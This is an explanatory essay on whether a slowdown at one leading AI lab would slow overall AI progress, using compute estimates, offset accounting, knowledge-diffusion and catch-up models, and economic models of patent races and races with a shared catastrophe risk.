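# Would a slowdown at one leading AI lab slow AI progress overall?

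## What it means for one lab to slow AI overall

Frontier labs are the handful of companies whose artificial intelligence (AI) models are at or near the best capability available at a given time. Sometimes one of them slows down, perhaps because it halts work over safety worries, loses researchers to a competitor or runs short of money. This does not necessarily slow AI progress overall, because the other labs carry on and may gain some of what the slowed lab gives up.

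How much one lab's slowdown would delay AI overall matters both to people who want AI to slow down and to people who don't. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues for restraint because safety work is slow, and developers who lack the time to do it at each stage cannot make the next stage safe. For someone who expects AI to cure diseases or raise incomes, the same delay would postpone those benefits.

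### The companies at the frontier

Five companies could currently be called leading AI labs, all of them American-owned. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much compute each had at the end of 2025. Compute means the chips, data centres and power that train and run AI models. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The shares in the last column are based on its median estimates.

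| Lab | Models | Compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok | 615,000 | 10% |

These figures are rough. The 90% range for Google DeepMind is about 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more compute than OpenAI. Not all of this compute goes into research. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference, which means running finished models for users. A lab's research share is the fraction of its compute that it uses to make more capable models, and the lab can change that share without buying any chips.

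Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026.

### Four kinds of slowdown

In a chosen pause, a lab stops or postpones some of its work but keeps its staff, chips and money. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026. The pause is unilateral if no other lab has promised to match it. Rivals gain very little from it directly, because the lab doesn't give up any researchers or data centres. They do gain time, and perhaps some customers who would have bought the delayed model. Meanwhile, the paused lab can use chips meant for a training job to test safeguards or try out ideas for its next model, in which case it has postponed some of its progress rather than lost it.

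When researchers leave a lab, the lab keeps its chips, and the effect on overall AI progress depends largely on where the researchers go. Those who join a rival bring their skills and knowledge of what worked. Those who found a new company in the same industry (a spinout) must first find money and chips. Those who leave the field altogether add nothing to other labs' progress.

A loss of market value or funding slows a lab less directly. A lower share price limits what the lab can buy later, because new shares raise less money and pay in shares attracts fewer people, but it does not by itself take away the chips and researchers the lab already has. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026), one analyst's tally, values Anthropic, which is now publicly traded, at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI, which is still private, at $1.25 trillion. It puts Anthropic's revenue at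 an annual rate of $81 billion and its compute commitments at $895 billion. If those figures are roughly right, Anthropic needs either very fast growth or patient investors. Investors who lose faith in only one lab may move their money to its rival, but if they lose faith in AI as a whole, the rival will lose funding too.

A lab's collapse would free its staff, customers and chips all at once. This was a real possibility for OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, after its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. So if OpenAI or Anthropic closed, the owners of the chips it rented would still have them and would try to rent them to someone else.

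In practice the four run into one another. A long pause can drive researchers away, and a wave of departures can frighten investors.

### Two measures of "overall"

The capability frontier is the capability of the best model that any lab has at a given time. Total research effort is a different measure, which counts all the people, chips and money that the industry puts into making models more capable. A slowdown at one lab can reduce total research effort without changing the frontier.

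The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of language models into one score. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If Anthropic had stopped all research then, the frontier would have stayed at 166, but the industry would have lost all of Anthropic's research effort.

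It would not have stayed unaffected for long, though. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of lead since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. If Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in November without a slowdown, then from November onwards the best model in the world is worse than it would have been. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. Comparing the actual world with one in which a lab's researchers vanish gives a much bigger loss than comparing it with one in which they work at another lab.

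On Epoch AI's figures, the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to about seven weeks of progress. If OpenAI had stopped completely in September while Anthropic continued at the trend rate, the best available model would have been roughly seven weeks behind schedule from then on. That is a small delay, given that OpenAI has more than a quarter of the five labs' compute. But the estimate assumes that the runner-up would keep its pace with no leader to learn from, and that released models reflect where the labs stand. The scores are also noisy. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% range for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model of April 2026, runs from 156 to 166.

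It is not always clear which lab leads. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch AI's index, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). On Artificial Analysis's rival index, Fable 5.2 had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of commercially valuable work. The leader was clearer in 2023, when GPT-4 led for about a year. A halt at OpenAI then could have delayed the frontier by many months.

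Research effort changes more slowly and has more to do with where the frontier will be in a few years, but the answer it gives depends on what counts as the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had 28% of the five labs' compute but only 10 to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. Much of the rest of the world's AI compute serves other purposes, such as selecting posts for social media feeds, and a slowdown at OpenAI would hardly affect it. The 28% figure is therefore more relevant to progress at the frontier.

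Some people define "slowing" more broadly than either measure does. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace includes shifting effort from riskier work to other work, and halting whole categories of research until there is strong confidence in their safety. By her definition, a lab that moved its staff from very large models to small specialised ones would be slowing dangerous AI, even if it worked as hard as before.

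### The accounting

The progress that the slowed lab itself no longer makes is the direct loss. Others make up some fraction of it, the offset share. What remains is the net loss:

**net loss = direct loss × (1 − offset share)**

To find the offset share, add up what rivals gain from the slowdown, subtract what they lose by it, and divide by the direct loss:

**offset = gains from staff + gains from chips and capital + extra effort − lost spillovers**

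**offset share = offset ÷ direct loss**

Extra effort is what rivals do with their own resources in response to the other lab's slowdown. They might hurry to take the lead, or they might relax, which would make the term negative. Spillovers are the progress that others gain from one lab's work through papers, products, leaks, imitation or simply proof that something works. This term has a minus sign because a lab that does less research passes less on to others.

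In an example with invented numbers, the industry's total research input is 100 points. One lab supplies 30 of them and halves its effort, so the direct loss is 15 points. Rivals gain 6 points by hiring its people and 5 by taking over its chips, but they lose 2 in spillovers. The offset is 6 + 5 − 2 = 9 points, or 60% of the direct loss. The net loss is 6 points, which leaves the industry with 94.

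A 6% drop in research input may slow progress by less than 6%, because research usually has diminishing returns. The best ideas and experiments tend to come first. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of input, AI would advance about 3% more slowly, since the square root of 0.94 is about 0.97. A year's progress would then take about eleven days longer. With no offset, the pace would have fallen by 8%.

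Other invented numbers give very different results. In the middle column below, nobody takes over the staff or chips. In the last column, rivals take over both and add 8 points of effort of their own.

| | Partial offset | No reuse | Rivals speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gains from staff | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Gains from chips and capital | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Extra effort | 0 | 0 | 8 |
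| Lost spillovers | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Offset share | 60% | −13% | 113% |
| Net loss | 6 | 17 | −2 |
| Change in pace | −3% | −9% | +1% |

The middle column is closest to a chosen pause, in which the lab keeps its people and machines. A collapse causes a larger direct loss, but others can use nearly all of the people and machines it frees. For each point of direct loss, a pause could therefore slow AI more than a collapse would, provided that rivals do not speed up in response.

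Only one number in the example, the 30 points, has a real counterpart. It is close to OpenAI's 28% of the five labs' compute, if compute is a fair stand-in for research input. The example also treats a researcher or a chip as worth the same in any lab, though a good researcher with no chips may achieve little. And it leaves out time. The direct loss begins on the first day of a slowdown, while people take months to change jobs and chips may be tied up in contracts. The offset share therefore depends on the period measured, and could be near zero after a month and high after two years.

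A slowdown at one lab slows AI overall if the offset share is well below one, because others do little of the work the lab would have done. It has almost no effect if the share is close to one, because other labs soon put the same people, chips and ideas to use. It speeds AI up if the share is above one, because rivals add more progress than the slowed lab gave up.

### Judging a slowdown by more than its size

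In this accounting a point of progress counts the same whoever makes it and whenever it comes. Zach Stein-Perlman, whose essay sequence *Slowing AI* treats the subject from the standpoint of catastrophic risk, thinks that this misses most of what matters. Slowing AI is "not monolithic", he writes, and some ways of doing it are bad while others are great. His short introduction to the subject, from 2023, judges a slowdown by four variables:

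- **Time until critical systems.** These are AI systems that could cause an existential catastrophe if their aims were wrong, or do something decisive to avert one if their aims were right. More time before anyone deploys them is better.
- **Length of "crunch time".** This is the stretch just before that point, when such systems are near. Stein-Perlman values a month here above a month now, since safety researchers can then study models close to the dangerous ones.
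- **Safety level of the labs that build the critical systems.** It falls if a slowdown holds back the careful labs and leaves the careless ones alone.
- **Willingness to coordinate rather than race.** He expects more of it where the leading labs are few, trust one another and sit in the same country or in allied ones.

Progress at a leading lab tends to speed up other labs, so slowing it slows them a little too. Once a temporary slowdown ends, progress may run faster than before and partly catch up with the old trend. Critical systems would then still arrive later, but crunch time would be shorter. Labs that have coordinated once may also find it easier to do so again.

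Under this scheme, Stein-Perlman rates an early, unilateral slowdown by a leading, safety-conscious lab as bad. It delays dangerous AI slightly, but the lab loses its place at the frontier, from which it could have slowed down later, when the extra time would have been more valuable. He rates a joint slowdown of all the leading labs as great during crunch time but bad if it comes too early, because it uses up their lead over everyone else.

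He therefore thinks a slowdown with a low offset share can still be harmful if the wrong lab slows at the wrong moment. His verdicts depend heavily on his 2023 judgements that the leading labs were unusually careful and that crunch time had not begun. One commenter disputed the second judgement, saying that crunch time was already under way, especially since GPT-4.

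## What rivals gain from the leading lab's work

When a leading lab slows down, how much knowledge its rivals miss out on depends on how that knowledge reaches them. Some channels stop providing it soon after the lab stops work, while others continue for years.

### Papers and products

A paper that explains a training method spares other labs many of the failed experiments that led to it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is a well-documented example. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including trial runs, with a core team of 25 people. Meta needed about $6 million and 11 people to build a copy two years later. Newer chips explain part of the saving, but published research and free software had also made the job easier.

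If a lab stops, its old papers remain available and rivals lose only the ones it would have written next. That loss is probably smaller than it used to be, because the leading labs now publish less. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and training method.

Products show rivals less about how a lab works but more about what customers want. A rival can buy access to a model, find out what it does well and see which uses people pay for. Programming is the clearest recent example. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that coding and similar work lifted Anthropic's revenue to an annual rate above $65 billion. They judge that two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can now do many of the same tasks.

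A lab that pauses development normally keeps selling its existing models, so rivals can still study those. But they don't learn about the features and uses that the next model would have revealed. The same would be true if the lab finished that model without slowing down but kept it private.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A lab can also use distillation, which means sending another lab's model many questions or tasks, recording the answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. This is much cheaper than working out from scratch how to get good answers, and it requires only the access that ordinary customers have.

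If Chinese labs rely heavily on distillation, slower progress in the United States would slow them too. *America First*, a 2026 essay on whether the US could slow AI without a treaty, makes this argument. Its main example is Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The essay says Kimi K3 borrows something from American models but offers little evidence of how much, and it calls its own argument speculation. Chinese labs can also do more than copy. The essay points out that they have invented several techniques that American labs now use, and that they produce strong models with less compute.

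Rivals can distill the leader's model for as long as the leader sells it, but they can learn only a limited amount from a model that is no longer improving. Once a rival has caught up with that model, further progress has to come from its own research or from distilling a different model. A halt at one lab is therefore very different from a halt across the country, because if only Anthropic stopped, Moonshot could collect answers from OpenAI's newest model instead.

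### Leaks and theft

Secrets can also get out through hacking, spying or careless talk, and researchers who change employers take a lot of knowledge with them. Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage out of its case studies because they did not seem to have mattered by 2022. Leaks and espionage may matter more now that labs publish less and their models are worth more. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in August 2026, includes the argument that slowing American companies would leave Chinese ones with worse algorithms and models to steal.

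A pause limits how much there is to steal from a lab later, but it doesn't protect the secrets the lab already has. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, the thief gets the whole model at once, whether or not its developer is still working on a better one.

### Proof that something works

Rivals sometimes gain most from learning that an approach works. Before GPT-3, many researchers doubted that making language models much larger would make them much more useful. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something similar. They had not done so because they did not realise how useful such a model would be, or how predictably larger models improved. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up imitators, ahead of donated compute and free software.

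DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. It did not publish the results for another year, so outsiders would have thought it was much further behind than it was.

ChatGPT had a similar effect on Google. Google had announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but had not made it widely available. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it quickly attracted a huge audience. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April it merged its two main AI research groups, and in December it introduced Gemini. Google learned from ChatGPT that people wanted a chatbot and that waiting any longer could hurt its business, but it learned little about how to build one.

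The next big demonstration came in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a new kind of model trained by trial and error to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning from users and didn't publish the full method, but it showed that accuracy rose as the model spent longer thinking. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and published both the model and an account of its training. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of programming tasks, identifies R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can also reason before it answers, came out a month after R1.

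| Demonstration | Who followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | Gopher (DeepMind, December 2020) | 7 months |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) | 23 months |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Bard (Google, March 2023) | under 4 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Llama 3 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 16 months |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | R1 (DeepSeek, January 2025) | 4 months |

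These times are not strictly comparable. Bard was a weaker rival product, while Llama 3 405B roughly matched GPT-4's ability. R1 was a technical success, but according to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used it for economically valuable work.

The gaps between releases also don't show how long rivals would have needed to find the same ideas by themselves, which is the delay that matters for a slowdown. DeepSeek took four months to follow o1 after seeing that it worked. Without o1, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to put serious effort into the idea, or it might have been about to do so anyway.

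Rivals already know that large language models work, that people will pay for them and that they do better when they reason at length. A halt at the leading lab would not take that knowledge away, but it could deprive rivals of the next surprising result of this kind, if there is one and if that lab would have been the first to find it.

### How far behind the followers are

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI reports a four-month lag for the first five months of 2026, but it uses a generous definition of catching up. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed model once the closed one is no longer better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average lag is six months. The gap averaged 8 index points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's usual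 pace of 14 points a year.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may still be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed labs also sometimes don't release their most capable models.

How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models varies with the task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. It was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Individual models sometimes catch up faster. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's index, found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, and the best closed model at the time scored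 60.

For a slowdown at one lab, the distance to the next closed lab matters more, and that is usually only a matter of weeks.

None of these figures shows how much the followers depend on the leader. Two labs could both be six months behind, with the same results, for different reasons. One might do all its own research but have started later, so it would carry on at the same speed if the leader stopped. The other might get most of its progress by copying the leader, so it would slow down as it ran out of things to copy.

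### A model of catching up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has put this difference into an equation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries, one of which leads the other in AI. In simplified form, the follower's monthly progress is:

**progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)**

The second term is diffusion, meaning all the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. δ (delta) is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower far behind learns quickly because it has a lot to copy. It learns more slowly as it catches up, and has nothing left to copy once it reaches the leader's level.

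This is why catching up can take longer than the lag. Suppose that the leader gains one point of capability a month and the follower is six points, or six months, behind. The follower is also gaining a point a month, of which 0.2 comes from its own research and 0.8 from the leader. Then the leader stops completely. If the follower kept its speed it would catch up in six months, but the part it gets from the leader shrinks with the gap:

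| Months after the leader stops | Gap left | Own research per month | Diffusion per month | Total progress per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

It takes twelve months rather than six, and by the end the follower is moving at a fifth of its old speed. Gan's general formula for the catch-up time, when the speed of own research is constant, is

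**T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ**

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader stops. Here u is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 and δ is 0.8 ÷ 6 = 0.133, which gives 12.1 months.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models, but the result is similar. In his main scenario, a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. The follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts.

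Gan calculated the 81% from a published scenario, not from measurements. He took the scenario's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time and worked out how much diffusion would make them fit together. Other inputs give quite different answers. In the simple version of the model, a 12-month catch-up implies 94% diffusion if the follower starts four months behind, but 58% if it starts eight months behind. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and he chose them for rival countries, not for companies such as OpenAI and Google.

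Labs of similar size would probably catch up faster than the follower in Gan's main scenario, which has the research power that a lab would get from less than 2% of the leader's compute. When Gan keeps the six-month lag but lowers diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress to 41%, and the follower's own research makes up the difference, catching up takes 7.6 months. If the follower gets nothing from diffusion but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in only 4.4 months, because it has more compute than the leader had when it covered the same ground. Google DeepMind, whose compute may well match OpenAI's, looks much more like this equal-compute follower than the one in the main scenario.

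The model also has only one leader. If one of five frontier labs stops, other labs can still learn from the remaining four, and a lab stops gaining from diffusion only when it reaches the frontier. This is another reason to expect a smaller loss from a halt at one lab than from a halt across a whole country.

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead for longer. In the simple version, the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower would through its own research, which is 0.2 points a month in the example. In Gan's main scenario, the leader could cut the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to about 0.9% and still stay ahead. This result depends on the follower being very weak on its own, and it would not hold against a lab with equal compute.

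Better security also lengthens the catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. A lab that paused could therefore protect some of its lead by guarding its methods more carefully, but this would also hinder its rivals' safety work if that work relied on the same knowledge.

The "clock" in Gan's title concerns a pause that both countries have agreed to. Their capabilities stay frozen while their compute keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can advance. After a two-year pause, the follower would need 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12. If one lab paused alone, its rivals could also catch up faster as they bought more chips, and they could keep advancing during the pause.

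In Gan's equation, the leader learns nothing from the follower, even after the follower overtakes it. Real labs learn from whoever is ahead, and sometimes from those behind. In 2022, for instance, DeepMind published a better way to balance a model's size against the amount of its training data. Rethink Priorities estimates that this would cut the compute needed for a model like GPT-3 to about a third. A lab that returned from a pause could pick up a year of its rivals' discoveries fairly easily, so part of its direct loss would be temporary.

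### Would others have found the same ideas?

Some people think the leading labs matter far more than their share of compute suggests. In an online debate about slowing AI, one participant recalled how sceptical academic researchers were when OpenAI published its evidence that language models improve predictably as they get larger. The participant argued that if OpenAI had not pursued the idea, it might have gone out of fashion, and nobody else might have put serious money into it for years or even decades. Neural networks themselves were out of favour for long periods.

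In a later discussion, another commenter applied the same reasoning to o1. Plenty of researchers had been experimenting with ways to train models to reason, but others invested heavily in the idea only after OpenAI showed an impressive result. This commenter guessed that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later. Another pointed out that breakthroughs often come from a small team with an unpopular idea, and that losing just that team could make a big difference.

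Rethink Priorities gives a much lower estimate for GPT-3. It estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another group would have built a model as capable as GPT-3 or discovered the scaling laws behind it in about six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, but it draws on detailed case studies, and DeepMind had already begun to build larger language models before GPT-3 appeared. A delay of many years therefore looks unlikely even for 2020, when only a few labs were trying to build such models.

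The case for a long delay has weakened since then. The main ideas are public, thousands of people know how to use them, and models bring in tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue. Some labs may not cover their costs, but investors no longer need OpenAI to prove that there is a market. One reply to the argument about OpenAI was that language models already looked so promising in 2023 that the field would lose only a year or two if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all disappeared.

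We can't tell from the current lag whether a delay of a year or two is more likely than one of five to ten years. In the example of the follower six months behind, suppose the leaders would have gained another 24 points over two years. If they stop and the followers do all their own research, the followers reach that level six months late. If the followers rely on the leaders for 80% of their progress, they need one year to catch up and ten more to gain the 24 points, so they arrive nine years late. Nine years is too pessimistic because it assumes that the followers' own research never speeds up. If every lab's research capacity doubles each year, as Gan assumes, the delay falls to about two years.

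The longer delays would happen only if all the leaders stopped at once. If only one stopped, several others of roughly the same strength would still be looking for the next big idea, and they are already convinced that AI is worth the money. Losing the stopped lab's spillovers would then probably delay progress by weeks or a few months, unless that lab was pursuing something important that the others had dismissed. A better estimate would require knowing how much of a follower's progress comes from the leaders' public models. *America First* calls for this figure, but nobody has a reliable one yet.

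## How rivals change their own pace when one lab holds back

If Anthropic halted its research, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have all their researchers and chips, but they might use them differently. The "extra effort" term in the accounting covers this change, which can cancel part of a slowdown or make it worse.

A rival might speed up because it sees a chance to take the lead and win customers who want the best model. It could move chips from serving users to research, or shorten its safety tests. It might also carry on as before. A lab that already puts every spare chip into research can't add much, and if there were five labs at the frontier, each of the remaining four would still have three others to compete with.

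A rival might instead slow down, because it no longer has to hurry to keep up. Some labs may already have been waiting for the slowed lab to release first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a firm can delay its own release to learn from what happens when a rival goes first. If the rival then holds back, the firm has to wait longer or take the risk of going first itself.

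A rival's response also depends on how dangerous it thinks the research is. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3% but carry a 2% chance of disaster. The firm continues whether or not its rival stops. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the firm wants to stop only if its rival also stops, because stopping alone would mean losing market share while still facing the risk from the rival's research. One lab's halt could therefore slow its rivals a lot, but only if they think the danger is large.

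### Patent races

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s, using models of firms racing to make and patent a discovery. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms that each spend a sum at the start. A firm that spends more is likely to finish sooner, but luck also matters, and only the first to finish wins the prize. When there are more rivals, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win, but the discovery still tends to come sooner because more firms are trying.

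In Loury's model, when one firm spends less, the others spend slightly more, and vice versa. Suppose there are three equal firms, and each firm's monthly chance of making the discovery rises with the square root of its spending. If one firm leaves, the other two each raise their chance by about 6%, which makes up for 12% of the chance lost with the third firm. The expected wait grows by 41%, compared with 50% if the other two had not reacted.

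Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, got the opposite reaction by changing one assumption. Their firms pay for research month by month until one wins. A fast rival lowers the total cost of a high monthly budget, because the race will end sooner. When a rival leaves, the race lasts longer, so the remaining firms spend less each month. In the same example with three firms, when one leaves, each of the other two lowers its chance of success by a sixth, and the expected wait becomes 80% longer.

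AI labs resemble both models. They sign contracts for chips years ahead, which is like the upfront spending in Loury's model. But they can change how much of that compute goes to research at any time, though using more for research leaves less to sell to customers. So we can't tell from the patent models whether rivals would speed up, but in both models a firm's exit delays the discovery.

Neither model has a leader, since each firm waits for a single success. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) split the race into steps, so firms can see who is ahead. They found that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

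How rivals respond depends on which lab holds back. If the leader pauses, the gap narrows and its closest rival has a reason to push harder, whereas a pause by the second-place lab widens the gap and lets the leader relax. During a long pause by the leader, its rival could speed up while it is catching up, then ease off once it is well ahead.

A follower that is far behind may give up. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a follower competes hard if it could still jump ahead, but should drop out if the leader can make sure of staying in front. The lead in AI changes hands so often that the labs near the top have little reason to give up.

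Laboratory experiments give some support to this theory's claim that people work harder in a close race, but little to its claim that leaders try harder than followers. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found that players put in the most effort when they were level. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, had people play Harris and Vickers' race. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap grew.

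### A race with a shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three equal labs that could end in a catastrophe for everyone, whereas a firm that loses a patent race only wastes its money. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute doubles every six months. At a research share of 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI is 75%. A slower takeoff lowers this probability because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous models exist.

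One lab wins a commercial prize at the end, and finishing early improves a lab's odds. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together. Each lab also has a stake, which is value it keeps whoever wins. In the main calculation, the prize is worth three times one lab's stake. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the prize and all the stakes.

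Suppose one of these labs considers finishing a month later. The delay costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money arrives later. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which costs another 2.5%. The lab will therefore accept the delay only if it becomes at least 2.75% more likely to survive and collect the payoff.

But the delay makes only this lab's own models safer, and they account for a third of the danger. If all three labs took an extra month, the gain in safety would be three times as large. So the lab slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would raise the chance of survival by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

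If all three labs finish a month later, their chances of winning don't change. They lose only the 0.25% from waiting for the money, and the whole gain in safety counts. The delay is therefore worthwhile for the industry as a whole if it makes survival just 0.25% more likely.

| | One racing lab | All three labs together |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting for the money | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Cost of worse odds of winning | 2.5% | 0 |
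| Part of the safety gain that counts | one third | all |
| Safety gain needed to accept a month's delay | 8.3% | 0.25% |

Each lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as the industry as a whole would. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, they would all cut their research share to 0.06%. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of a catastrophe would be 6%.

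The model doesn't prove that real labs race this hard. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumed the research share of 50%. He then calculated how much a head start must help for three competing labs to choose that share. If a head start helps half as much, they choose 8% and take 29 months. If it helps twice as much, they choose 95%, the most the model allows, and take 15 months.

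The labs would have much less reason to race if they could not keep their discoveries secret. In an extreme version of the model, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead, and they all slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real labs keep much of their work secret, but the more of it leaks, the less a rival gains by speeding up when another lab pauses.

### When one of three labs slows down

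If one lab slows down, its two rivals become more likely to win the prize. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they have reason to be careful. But a head start may also be worth more to them, which would encourage them to speed up. A head start changes a lab's odds most when its chance of winning is about even, and a lab with a small chance gets closer to even when a competitor drops back.

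For a small slowdown, Gan finds that rivals slow down too if

**prize ÷ stake > N × (N − 2)**

where N is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller than this, they speed up. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times the stake. It is exactly three times the stake in Gan's main calculation, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others. He did not measure this ratio, and a slightly different guess would have tipped the result one way or the other.

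With five labs, the number at the frontier now, rivals would slow down only if the prize were more than 15 times the stake, which would mean that the winner takes nearly everything. If the prize were three times the stake and one of the five labs dropped out, a month's head start would become about 7% more valuable to each of the others. They would want to speed up, but in Gan's main calculation five labs are already putting as much compute into research as they can.

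A large slowdown by one of three labs leads the other two to slow down. The last row of the table below shows one lab cutting its research to almost nothing. The finishing dates are calculated from Gan's formula and don't appear in his paper.

| Slowed lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Rivals finish after | Probability of a catastrophe | Probability if all three labs slow this much |
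|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

The formula for the number of months, T, at a research share of x percent is

**T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ x))**

A lab that cuts the share of its compute it spends on research from 50% to 25% takes 22 months instead of 18 to make the same progress. If it cuts the share to 35%, it takes about 20 months. Halving the share doesn't double the time, partly because progress rises only with the square root of research compute, and partly because the lab's total compute keeps growing, so it has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

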